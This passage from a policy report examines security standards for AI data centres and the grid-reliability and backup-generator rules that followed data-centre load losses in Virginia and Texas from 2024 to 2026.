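In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running finished models. This technology includes links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. However, the sites would have fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so they would not protect a model that serves the public.

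### NIST's draft for the computers

NIST's draft SP 800-239 covers a wider range of sites, including those that serve the public or share their machines among many customers. Guo and Tomlinson divide the computing environment into four zones. Users and administrators connect through the access zone, and staff configure and monitor the machines from the management zone. The computing zone contains the accelerators, and the data storage zone holds training data and models.

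The access zone matters more at a frontier AI site than in a scientific supercomputer because it receives requests from the public. An attacker can send many ordinary-looking questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, copying some of the original's abilities without accessing its weights. Requests that need unusually heavy computation can also tie up the service.

In the computing zone, customers who share an accelerator may find traces of one another's data in its memory if the system does not clear it between jobs. They might also attack one another through power or heat. An attacker who controls a server's firmware, the software built into its components, can keep that control even after the operating system is reinstalled. Guo and Tomlinson also treat autonomous AI agents as possible insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

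Even with no attacker, defective chips can silently produce wrong results, and at this scale hardware fails daily or even hourly.

The draft's recommendations are fairly general. It says operators should log requests and answers, verify every user and device each time they connect, and use hardware that protects data during computation. It also says a person should approve a model before it goes into service. For high-security sites, it mentions limits on data entering and leaving, as in the SL5 draft, but gives no figures. It also suggests redundant hardware, and software that repeats only the lost part of a training step after a fault, so the whole run need not restart from its last checkpoint.

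Guo and Tomlinson criticise audits that examine a system at a single moment, because models and data change constantly. They propose building continuous checks into a site from the start, which would address a weakness of the older certificates. The draft does not specify what result would count as a failure. It is a threat analysis meant as groundwork for later guidelines, and an auditor could not yet certify a site against it. The public comment period ended on September 25, 2026.

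TS 104 033, a technical specification from the European standards body ETSI, covers the security of AI computing platforms. It applies to their hardware and basic software rather than the building, and is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

### The separate effort on buildings

Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. They describe threats from suppliers and insiders but do not cover those subjects in full. They acknowledge that an attack on power or cooling could shut down the service, but leave operational technology (OT) to "a separate ongoing effort".

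NIST held an online workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, a few days before comments opened on the draft, and it is the clearest evidence of how far that effort has come. The event's web page, *Securing AI Data Center*, describes the workshop as part of NIST's standards work and lists OT, construction and power among the topics. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes a discussion group on facilities, led by two people from the Defense Department's supercomputing programme, and a session of four talks on OT, construction and physical security.

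Outside organisations gave all four talks. Two speakers came from the company SMET.ai, and one of them discussed gaps between traditional building practice and AI infrastructure. A speaker from Hewlett Packard Enterprise discussed how to use AI agents securely to manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. The SL5 Task Force presented "AI705", an overlay that adapts the government's construction directive to AI data centres. In other sessions, Tomlinson presented a framework for an AI data-centre security standard, and a RAND researcher presented a standard for SL3.

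The programme suggests that NIST was still gathering ideas about buildings in July, while its analysis of the computers was ready for public comment. An operator could consult a federal draft on server firmware before it had comparable guidance on pump controllers. General OT guidance exists, including the NIST guide now under revision, but NIST did not write that guide for AI sites.

### Security that can reduce availability

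The three main documents treat availability very differently, and none sets a minimum period of backup power.

| Document | Status | Availability | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels (2024) | Published research, voluntary | Outside the scope, and secondary to security at SL5 | No figures for batteries, generators or fuel |
| SL5 standard (March 2026) | Draft version 0.1, voluntary | One of three stated goals, with confidentiality and integrity | Power conditioning against spying, but no control for emergency power |
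| NIST SP 800-239 (July 2026) | Draft, voluntary for private companies | Redundant hardware, checkpoints and recovery from faults | Left to the separate effort |

The gap in the SL5 draft may be temporary. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on a US defence standard that incorporates FedRAMP's high baseline. If they carry over the emergency-power control from SP 800-53's own high baseline, an operator would need an alternative power supply for long outages.

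Greater security would sometimes make outages longer. RAND's SL5 benchmark would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. Under the SL5 draft, an electrician called at night to a failed power unit inside a Red Zone might have to wait for an escort with the highest clearance. The encryption devices between sites are supposed to block all traffic if they fail, which protects the data but cuts the link. The draft also leaves open how to provide spares for these devices.

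These drawbacks may be acceptable for a training site, because the run can resume later. But the alarms, electronic locks and monitoring systems still need power during a blackout, even if the accelerators do not. An operator that decides against generators for its GPUs, as Microsoft did at Fairwater, would need a separate source of backup power for its security equipment. The SL5 draft refers to the government's construction directive for its alarm rules, so an assessor would have to check that directive for any requirement on backup power.

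A cooling controller could also remain outside the isolated network, because the Red Zone rule applies to systems with a network path to protected information and a building network can be separate. The weights would then stay secret, but the site would still be vulnerable to the kind of cooling attack described earlier.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

RAND's levels, the SL5 draft and SP 800-239 do not legally bind private companies on their own. A NIST publication usually becomes binding on a company when an agency or a purchasing rule makes it a condition of a government contract and the company signs that contract.

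In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects that the final version of SP 800-239 could become a requirement for federal contractors, as two other NIST publications have. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and some individual purchases require SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply-chain security. Wiley helps companies comment on NIST drafts, so it has a commercial interest in stressing their importance, but both precedents are real.

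This route is relatively quick because it needs no new act of Congress. Its coverage depends on what the government buys and how the contract defines the system, so it could, like FedRAMP, miss training clusters and developers with no federal customers.

A later RAND report on compliance describes some alternatives. The government could enforce standards on all developers of high-risk models, or authorise developers for federal use. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply, or companies could regulate themselves with more technical help and intelligence from the government. Only government enforcement would clearly reach a developer of high-risk models that did not want to take part.

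The main weakness of the SL5 draft as a source of assurance is that the developer's own security chief decides whether the site meets the requirements. A contract could also correct this. A federal customer could adopt the draft's construction and network requirements but insist that a government inspector make that decision.

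## Data centres that drop off the grid, and the rules that followed, 2024 to 2026

Rules on how data centres behave on the grid are closer to becoming federal requirements than the draft security standards are, because large groups of data centres in Virginia have repeatedly switched to backup power at the same time. The largest event, on July 22, 2026, removed about 3,800 MW of demand in under two minutes.

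### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes the first large event. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so utilities set their breakers to reconnect a line automatically soon after it trips. The breakers at each end of this line tried to reconnect it three times, and each attempt lowered the voltage nearby because the short circuit was still there.

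| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 milliseconds | The arrestor fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 milliseconds | Both ends of the line reconnect together |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 milliseconds | One end tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 milliseconds | The other end tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 milliseconds | The first end makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 milliseconds | The other end makes its last attempt |

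Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Each dip lasted longer than the 20 milliseconds or so that servers can run without input power, so it was reasonable for the UPS systems to take over. But the six dips together lasted only a third of a second, which would barely have drained a battery. The grid had trouble because many sites did not reconnect afterwards.

Whether a site returned to the grid automatically depended on its equipment. An ordinary battery UPS returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, typically stays on the engine until staff switch it back. Some sites also had a controller that counted voltage dips, a scheme that Bauer (2025) called "3 strikes you're out" in slides for NERC. After a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, the controller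 moved the site to backup power and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand.

About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centres. The utility's equipment had disconnected none of it. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60.

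The counters probably worked as their owners intended. Repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail, and an evening on diesel costs much less than a hall full of crashed servers. The utility could also have avoided the problem by leaving more than a minute between each pair of reconnection attempts, because a counter set to three dips a minute would then never have reached three. NERC now advises utilities to consider data centres when they set these timings, although a longer delay would also keep lines out of service longer after harmless faults.

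### Why losing demand is dangerous

When demand drops suddenly, the surplus power raises the grid's frequency. The Eastern Interconnection, which serves most of eastern North America, is so large that losing 1,500 MW of demand raised its frequency only from about 60 hertz to 60.047. The frequency settled back within about four minutes.

Voltage problems are more local. Heavy flows of power lower the voltage along a line, so utilities connect capacitor banks to raise it. If the flow stops while the capacitors are still connected, the voltage overshoots. In 2024 it reached 7 percent above nominal, and operators had to disconnect capacitor banks to bring it down. A higher overshoot could cause nearby power stations or other customers to disconnect, which a NERC working group quoted by Steptoe calls "a cascading effect". The grid could then go quickly from a surplus of power to a shortage.

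Reconnecting is also risky, because 1,500 MW of servers returning at once would suddenly draw as much power as a large power station produces. NERC therefore recommends that agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers may reconnect.

NERC's review of the 2024 event found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that threatened reliability. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the event could have led to blackouts across Virginia if operators had not acted, but NERC's account is more credible because it had the measurements. NERC was concerned that planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for losing this much demand, and that the amount of demand that could be lost was growing quickly.

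### Larger losses in Virginia, and events elsewhere

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, recorded another loss of about 1,500 MW on February 17, 2025. The event on July 22, 2026 was two and a half times as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account, and Dominion, the local utility, presented preliminary findings alongside it.

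At 7:56 that morning, a conductor on a 230 kV line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The breakers again tried to reconnect a line with a permanent fault. Twenty-four seconds after the line first opened, Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW, and about a minute later it logged another of 1,099 MW. Henry's figure of roughly 3,000 MW matches the first loss, which probably explains why it is lower than Howland's 3.8 GW. Dominion's area lost about 22 percent of its demand.

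PJM says more sites switched to backup because the first loss raised the voltage. If so, a mild version of the feared cascade has already happened. However, the line's last failed reconnection came only ten seconds before the second loss, so another voltage dip may have contributed.

Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought supply and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour. Dominion also found that one data centre had fed current into the short circuit, so it had not separated cleanly from the grid.

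A larger loss is possible. The two main clusters of data centres in Northern Virginia have peak demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, although not necessarily at the same time.

According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*, NERC told FERC in March 2026 that data centres had also responded to grid instability in Texas, and had sometimes made it worse. Texas has its own grid, much smaller than the one serving Virginia, so losing the same amount of demand there would move the frequency further. In January, NERC (2026) announced a separate review of cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during line faults, even though the grid's protection had cleared those faults normally.

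### What the first alert revealed

NERC can send alerts to the companies on its registry much faster than it can write a standard. In September 2025 it issued a Level 2 (recommendation) alert about large loads. The alert advised planners to allow for many sites disconnecting together and returning slowly, and for demand that swings within a minute. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* gives January 28, 2026 as the deadline for responses.

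In a combined report that March, NERC concluded that companies "generally did not have sufficient processes, procedures, or methods" to address the risks from computational loads, its term for electricity demand from servers, storage and networking equipment. So some of the responsibility lay with utilities and grid operators, which were connecting a new kind of customer using methods developed for older kinds. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC wanted a stronger alert so that companies would start reducing the risk while it wrote new rules.

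### The seven essential actions

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued that stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It is a Level 3 alert, the highest, and lists seven "essential actions". NERC sent it to transmission owners, planners and grid operators, but did not require answers from data centres because they were not on its registry.

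| Action | Who should take it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models | Planners and transmission owners | Decide what data they need from each data centre and make it a condition of connection |
| 2. Studies | Planners | Find out how much computational load an area can support, and what would happen if many sites dropped off together |
| 3. Changes | Planning coordinators | Review a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use |
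| 4. Commissioning | Transmission owners | Test the finished site before normal operation |
| 5. Line faults | Planners and transmission owners | Study how sites respond to ordinary faults and correct problems on the grid's side |
| 6. Recording | Transmission owners | Install fault recorders at data centres, or get access to the sites' own |
| 7. Communication | Grid operators | Set up direct contact with data centres and give them instructions that prevent emergencies |

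The first action covers most of the information grid operators lacked in 2024. Planners should collect the settings and layout of the UPS, the voltage at which the site switches to backup power, and the voltage and delay at which it returns to the grid. They should also find out how fast the site's demand can rise or fall, and when it would move to on-site generation. NERC wants them to model cooling separately from computing. It also wants to know whether a site trains AI models, serves users or does something else.

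These questions concern how the data centre affects the grid. They do not cover how much fuel is in the tanks or how long the generators could run.

The fourth action would provide stronger evidence than settings on paper. Where possible, transmission owners should test the site at full load and at no load, with the voltage 10 percent above and below normal and the computers installed and running. They should also test each operating mode of the site's power equipment, such as a UPS's economy mode. But voltage fell by at least 60 percent in the dips of 2024, so a site could pass the 10 percent test and still drop off the grid in a real fault.

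In 2024, NERC's investigators had to ask data-centre owners why their demand had fallen. Fault recorders help to supply this information. NERC recommends that they record continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution when a disturbance occurs. Engineers could then compare a site's actual response with its modelled response.

The fifth action aims to stop ordinary line faults from cutting off data centres, but NERC excludes reductions in demand that the customer's own equipment starts, as happened in Virginia. For those, transmission owners should work with data centres "where possible" to improve ride-through (the ability to stay connected during a short disturbance), but the alert gives them no power to require it.

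### Companies had to answer but not to act

Even NERC has been inconsistent about whether the alert is binding. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that companies on the registry "must implement" the seven actions, but the alert itself says that it "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take them and that companies will not be penalised if they don't. The alert's wording takes precedence, though a company could still face a penalty if the same failure broke an existing reliability standard.

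Only the reporting was compulsory. Under Rule 810 of NERC's procedures, companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and answer its questions by August 3. The alert had 33 questions, but each type of company answered only some of them. Most asked whether the company already took a given action, planned to, or had no plans to. Companies that planned to act selected a year or "Beyond 2028", and those with no plans had to explain why. Companies also rated the work involved as low, significant or "cumbersome".

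The August answers go to FERC in an anonymised report that combines the American responses, and NERC's confidentiality rules also apply to anything it publishes. The totals offer limited assurance because they record what utilities say about their own procedures, with no supporting evidence required, and cannot show how any particular data centre would behave. Later that month, NERC (2026) relied on the answers to the first alert when it explained its revised plan to register data centres.

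### The Computational Load Entity

NERC proposed a new type of registration to bring data centres under its standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) describes this as a way to carry out the central recommendation of NERC's March study of gaps in the rules. The April draft called the new type a "Computational Load Entity" and applied it to sites that drew at least 20 MW, connected at 60 kV or above, and had at least 1 MW of computing equipment. This definition might also have covered some sites that were not primarily data centres, such as a steelworks with a large server room.

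NERC revised the draft on August 19. It replaced the single category with two, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, and raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV. The site must now "primarily" contain computing infrastructure, which should exclude the steelworks.

*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, estimates that the US could have 79,500 MW of data-centre load by the end of 2027. The 50 MW threshold would cover 86 percent of that load, while a 75 MW threshold, which Texas uses for large customers of all kinds, would cover 80 percent. These estimates are based on answers to NERC's alerts and data from a commercial provider.

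Coverage may be lower in the places that have caused the most concern. The 60 data centres in the 2024 event lost an average of 25 MW each. Some may have been parts of larger sites, and a site can lose only part of its demand, but many could still be too small to register. The April threshold of 20 MW would have covered more of them. Frontier training campuses would easily exceed either threshold, but the definition excludes those with no grid connection.

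Distinguishing owners from operators helps with sites that involve several companies, but does not settle every case. A landlord might register as the owner even though its tenants own the UPS units whose settings matter most. The landlord would then need contracts that require the tenants to provide the information and keep it up to date.

The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on July 16, FERC told NERC to file the first standards by December 31 and said it expected the registration criteria by the same date. The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026)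 noted that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and Patel reports that PJM filed a separate one that month. Brinckman estimates that FERC will approve NERC's package in the first quarter of 2027.

### What registered data centres would have to do

Three new standards would apply, all adapted from rules for companies already on the registry. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarises the August drafts.

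CLO-001 covers connection and modelling. Owners would have to provide data on how their sites trip, ride through disturbances and recover, and on the expected use of the computers. They would have to update the data at least every 13 months and document that the model matches the installed equipment's settings. Under CLO-002, data centres would have to provide operating data, keep a line of communication open with grid operators and follow the operators' instructions. CLO-003 would require fault recorders and a process for coordinating protection settings. Many of these requirements would make voluntary actions in the May alert mandatory, and some would apply directly to data centres.

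This would be much closer to assurance, for the grid's purposes, than anything data centres now provide. The duties are specific, the recorders can reveal a wrong model, and NERC's regional bodies could audit the owner. But the first standards would not forbid a site from dropping off the grid as the Virginia sites did. An owner could comply fully by installing a recorder and accurately reporting that its site leaves the grid after three voltage dips in a minute.

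PJM expects a minimum ride-through requirement to become part of a reliability standard in 2027. Henry reports that a draft NERC paper recommends using ERCOT's recently adopted rule as the starting point. The standard's drafters would have to decide how to treat cooling equipment and existing sites, and how to coordinate a data centre's duties with those of a power plant that shares its grid connection. This coordination matters for the 400 MW example described earlier, where a fault could disconnect the computers and leave the turbines running.

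Data-centre operators have reason to be wary of the standards. The Uptime Institute (2026) told its members in July that they would "radically alter the relationship" between grid companies and data centres. It saw tension in basing them on rules for power stations, which it regards as more stable than data centres. Uptime's customers include data-centre operators, but its concern is fair, since a site may change its chips and power equipment several times during the life of a gas turbine. The 13-month updates and the reviews after major changes partly address this.

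Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, questions the pace, noting that the schedule assumes NERC can draft, ballot and file its answer within four months. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, had urged industry leaders in August to pass the proposals on the first ballot, citing the July event. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centres that disconnected: "They should not disconnect from the grid." His reason was that the grid had cleared the fault normally.

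### Whether the CIP standards would apply

Registration would probably not bring a data centre under NERC's CIP cybersecurity rules, at least at first. Each CIP standard lists the types of registered company it covers, and none lists the new owner and operator categories. None of the three new standards draws on a CIP standard either. The controllers for a site's chillers and UPS would therefore stay outside the CIP rules.

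NERC could extend CIP to data centres later, but it would have to add the new categories to the lists and write criteria for rating a site's control systems. Meier reports that NERC's large-loads group has sent a security white paper and a request for a security standard to a separate working group. This is an early step and may not result in a CIP standard.

In the meantime, the new rules could increase the need for such protection. The May alert suggests that grid operators might send instructions to data centres through SCADA remote-control systems. A grid operator's control centre is subject to CIP, but the data centre equipment that receives the instructions may not be. If that equipment could reduce the site's demand automatically, an intruder who gained access to it might be able to reduce demand too. Spoken instructions, for which CLO-002 would require training, are slower but avoid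 this risk.

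## Disclosing and calling on backup generators, 2025 to 2026

When data centres in Virginia switched to backup power in 2024 and 2026, the grid already had enough electricity, so the switch left it with a surplus. In a shortage, the same switch would help by leaving more power for everyone else. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator order some large sites to switch to backup power, and in January 2026 the US Department of Energy used emergency powers for the same purpose.

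### Which generators Texas sites must disclose

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is a binding law that directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas to set connection standards for large customers of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. The standards apply only to customers who request a new or expanded connection that would bring a site's total load above 75 MW. The commission may lower that threshold but not raise it.

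Each of these customers must give its utility information about its "on-site backup generating facilities", and the utility must pass that information to ERCOT. The law defines these facilities as generators that cannot export energy to the transmission grid and that can together serve at least half of the site's demand.

The first condition excludes most large behind-the-meter plants, such as the 400 MW gas plant in the earlier example, which can sell its spare power. Under a separate part of the law, the commission can require new large customers that draw directly on an existing power station to reduce their load during certain events.

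Senate Bill 6 does not list what an operator must disclose about its generators. A utility could ask for the number of engines, the fuel in the tanks, the starting time and the permitted running hours, or it could accept a single figure in megawatts. Either would count as "information about" the generators, but the megawatt figure alone would not show how long they could run.

The version first introduced in the Texas Legislature would have sent the information straight to ERCOT. Routing it through the utility makes some sense, since the utility also has to deliver any order to the site, but it means two organisations need to keep their records up to date.

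The law is less clear about whether information on backup generators is confidential. It forbids utilities to share what customers tell them about duplicate connection requests, except with the commission or ERCOT. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from a utility to check compliance with transmission planning standards is also confidential, and is exempt from the state's public-records law. The subsection on backup generators has no such clause. An operator could argue that the planning clause or another exception covers information about its generators, but the text does not settle the point. The law also does not require anyone to publish this information, so neighbours would have to ask for it and might be refused.

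### One generator either side of the line

Suppose two new sites each draw 100 MW and use 3 MW diesel generators. One has 17 generators and the other has 16. Both connected to the transmission network in 2026, and neither has any special exemption.

| | 17 generators | 16 generators |
|---|---|---|
| Combined capacity | 51 MW | 48 MW |
| Share of the site's demand | 51 percent | 48 percent |
| Must disclose its backup generators | Yes | No |
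| ERCOT can order it to run them or cut demand | Yes | No |
| Its utility must have a way to cut its supply in rolling blackouts | Yes | Yes |

The second site has 48 MW of working generators, but none of them count as "on-site backup generating facilities" under the law. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) summarised the duty the same way in October 2025, as a requirement to disclose backup generation that can serve at least 50 percent of on-site demand.

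The result depends on how the rule measures capacity and demand. If hot weather cuts each engine's output by 5 percent, the 17 generators can supply only about 48.5 MW, and the first site falls below the threshold. If the second site's demand falls to 90 MW, its 16 generators can serve 53 percent of it, and the site rises above the threshold. A site that adds computers without adding generators could also leave the scheme. A workable rule would have to define demand, such as the contracted maximum or the highest recorded level, and specify whether spare generators count.

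Few operators are likely to leave out a generator just to avoid the duty. Most sites are probably well above or well below 50 percent, with backup for nearly everything or for very little. A Texas site built to Microsoft's Fairwater design, which has no on-site generation for its GPUs, would almost certainly fall below 50 percent.

Such a site might still be very useful in a shortage because it could pause a training run. The 50 percent test is based on the generators a site owns, not on how easily it could reduce its computing. Senate Bill 6 partly makes up for this with a separate service in which customers of at least 75 MW compete to sell reductions in demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. The service is voluntary and excludes customers that already cut demand when wholesale prices rise.

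### When ERCOT can give the order

ERCOT must first set a threshold, before or during an energy emergency alert, at which it may warn these sites that an order could follow. Grid operators declare such alerts in three levels as reserves run short, and at Level 3 rolling blackouts are imminent or have begun. The warning must give "reasonable notice", but the law does not specify a number of hours.

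ERCOT must then use all available market services, except those that stabilise the grid's frequency, before it may direct the utility to require the site either to run its backup generators or to cut its load. The wording seems to let the customer choose between the two. It does not specify how large the cut must be, so ERCOT's procedures will have to prevent a 100 MW site from complying with a trivial cut.

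The order does not override emissions limits or other environmental rules. A site whose air permit allows no more generator running hours would have to reduce its computing instead.

Senate Bill 6 provides no payment for following the order. However, when ERCOT adjusts market prices, it must count the reduction as if it had cut off customers involuntarily. Without that adjustment, the fall in demand could push prices down during a shortage and discourage power stations from running.

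The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.S.B. 6*, which describes a committee version of the bill, reports that ERCOT expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 GW by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 GW in 2024, and that the sponsor wanted large customers to share the burden of shortages with households. That version also included a faster connection process for sites that agreed to be flexible for at least ten years, and financial penalties if those sites ignored ERCOT's instructions. The enacted law dropped both provisions, and its subsection on backup generators sets no penalty of its own.

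### The rule is in place but the procedure was still a draft

The commission carries out these provisions through rule 16 TAC 25.194, which it proposed in March 2026 and adopted on September 18. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission removed a non-refundable connection fee and extended the deadlines by which projects must start drawing power. Those changes mainly help developers financially. The commission could not drop the disclosure of backup generators, because under Senate Bill 6 the standards "must require" it.

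ERCOT also needs procedures and software before it can use its new authority. In May 2026, an ERCOT status report still gave no date for the process for obtaining utilities' transmission planning data, because that had to wait for the commission's rule (ERCOT, 2026). Meanwhile, ERCOT was building the Large Load Curtailment Manager to send instructions to large sites. According to ERCOT's June slides, the first version would handle only customers that share a connection with a power station, and a later release would add sites with 50 percent backup (ERCOT, 2026).

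In early September, ERCOT was still asking the industry to comment on how it should register these sites and send them orders. By the autumn of 2026, the law required disclosure, but the procedures for acting on the information were unfinished.

Texas has also begun to demand other kinds of disclosure. Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*, reports that in August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre's connection request. Projects that withhold information about their owners, finances, water use or effects on the community could lose access to the grid, though the list does not include backup generators. Losing a connection is a stronger threat than a modest fine, which a developer can treat as a business expense. DiGangi adds that Abbott paused new data-centre connections during the audit, when the queue stood at 474 GW,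 more than five times ERCOT's 2024 peak demand.

### The federal order during Winter Storm Fern

None of these measures was ready when Winter Storm Fern approached in January 2026. On January 22, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use backup generators at data centres and other major facilities. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026) describes a draft order that also covered battery storage and machines not synchronised with the grid.

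Two days later the department issued an order to ERCOT, which had applied for one. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the order's legal basis, lets the energy secretary require temporary changes in how electricity is generated and delivered during an emergency. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the public docket for the order, shows that it took effect at once and ran until 11:59 p.m. on January 27.

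| | Senate Bill 6 | Federal order to ERCOT |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Permanent state law | Binding for about four days |
| Sites | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with backup for at least half of demand | Data centres and other large customers with backup generation |
| Timing | After ERCOT has used its market services, except those for frequency | As a last resort, just before or during a Level 3 alert |
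| What ERCOT can require | Run the generators or cut demand | Run the generators |
| Environmental limits | Remain in force | A breach needed to comply with the order is not a violation |

Section 202(c) itself provides the exemption from environmental limits, with conditions. An order that conflicts with environmental law may require generation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and must keep environmental harm as low as practicable. The order expires within 90 days unless the department renews it.

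The federal order therefore covered older data centres that Senate Bill 6 leaves out, and removed the legal risk for a site that had used up its permitted hours. It was addressed to every large customer with backup power, but it could not give ERCOT an inventory of generators, so it was of limited use to a control room that did not know which customers had them.

### What the 35 GW estimate shows

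The Department of Energy justified its plan by estimating that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, and repeated the figure in *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). The department did not explain in either announcement how it reached the number, what share of the capacity belongs to data centres, or how much is in Texas. If every generator were a 3 MW diesel set, 35 GW would require nearly 12,000 of them.

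Even an accurate count of generators would overstate how much they could help the grid. A generator that cannot export can only replace power that its own site would otherwise take from the grid. The 100 MW site in the earlier example might own 34 generators, or 68 if it has a complete second set. The 68 generators would have a combined rating of 204 MW, but in both cases the grid gains at most 100 MW. If the department added up generator ratings, it counted a lot of spare equipment that could never relieve the grid. The total would also include generators with little fuel, and some at sites that were drawing hardly any power that day.

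This makes 35 GW a weak basis for planning. Backup generators might still help in a local emergency, since a few hundred megawatts can sometimes prevent a blackout.

### What ran, and at which sites

The order allowed generators to be used, but it does not show that any ran. It was a last resort, so it could have expired without ERCOT instructing any generator to run if reserves never fell far enough. The department's two January announcements do not give a figure for megawatts delivered under the order. The docket lists ERCOT's application, the original order, an amended version dated January 25 and a February 4 order granting a request for rehearing, but no account of generation. The department granted the rehearing eight days after the order expired, and doing so does not show that it thought it had been wrong.

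The department also announced measures for the Mid-Atlantic grid during the storm. Totals from other states require the same caution as the national estimate, because the orders covered factories and commercial buildings as well as data centres. The 300 MW reported for Florida is evidence about data centres only to the extent that data centres supplied it. If a hospital or water works ran its generators for a night, that would show that the method can work, but not whether an AI operator would start its generators when asked.

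A useful report would give the type of site, the hours of operation and the fall in demand at the meter. The fall in demand matters because a site might start its generators when it had already reduced its computing for other reasons. The order would then get credit for a reduction that would have happened anyway.

Another section 202(c) order followed in summer 2026, so emergency orders are not limited to winter storms. The generators' exhaust is more harmful in summer because sunlight turns nitrogen oxides into ground-level ozone.

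### Fuel for the grid or for the site

Operators buy backup generators for their own emergencies, and an order to run them for the grid uses up fuel stored for that purpose. A site with the 12 hours of fuel that the Uptime Institute requires would have four hours left after running at full load for eight. If an ice storm then brought down its power line, fuel trucks might not be able to reach it. The January order was in effect for more than three days, longer than even a 48-hour tank would last if the generators ran throughout.

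Running hours are usually a smaller problem. Eight hours is 4 percent of the roughly 200 hours a year that the international standard allows for an emergency-standby engine, although an air permit may allow fewer. Each switch to the generators and back also adds some risk of failure.

The operators' objections have good answers. A site that holds its generators back could still be cut off by rolling blackouts, and it would then burn its diesel without having helped anyone. A generator that is already running also cannot fail to start when the blackout comes. A training site may find it easiest to leave its generators off and stop the training run, which loses some time but uses no diesel. Senate Bill 6 allows an operator to comply by cutting its load. The federal order was less flexible in that respect, since it authorised ERCOT to call on generators.

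A site that serves users cannot reduce its computing as easily, so the operators' objection carries more weight there. As a compromise, the grid operator could call only on fuel above an agreed reserve, so that a site with 48 hours of fuel might offer 24 and keep the rest. Senate Bill 6 does not provide for a reserve, so an operator that has bought extra fuel to protect its customers could have to burn it for the grid first.

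The air-quality objection is that electricity users across the state get the savings while the exhaust stays near the data centre. Backup diesels usually have weaker pollution controls than power stations, and a large campus may have dozens of them. The dispute predates AI data centres. In 2015, in a case brought by Delaware's environmental agency, a federal appeals court struck down a rule that let emergency engines run for up to 100 hours a year to help the grid. It did so partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly addressed the argument that relying on such engines could weaken the grid by discouraging investment in other power sources.

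A few hours of diesel exhaust are probably acceptable if they prevent a blackout, which would force many more backup engines to start, including those at hospitals and homes. The case becomes much weaker if grid operators come to rely on the engines every summer. The last-resort condition is therefore important, and a public record of how often the engines run would help.

### What ERCOT would need to know beforehand

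The most important number is how much load each site can take off the grid at a given moment. It depends on whichever is lower, the generators' real output or the site's current demand, and both change with the weather and the computers' workload. A capacity figure that an operator filed when its site connected to the grid could be badly wrong a year later.

ERCOT would also need to know how long the site can run on backup power, which depends on current fuel levels and, under Senate Bill 6, the running hours left on the permit. Sites that depend on the same fuel supplier may run out of fuel at about the same time, so ERCOT cannot judge the risk by looking at each one separately.

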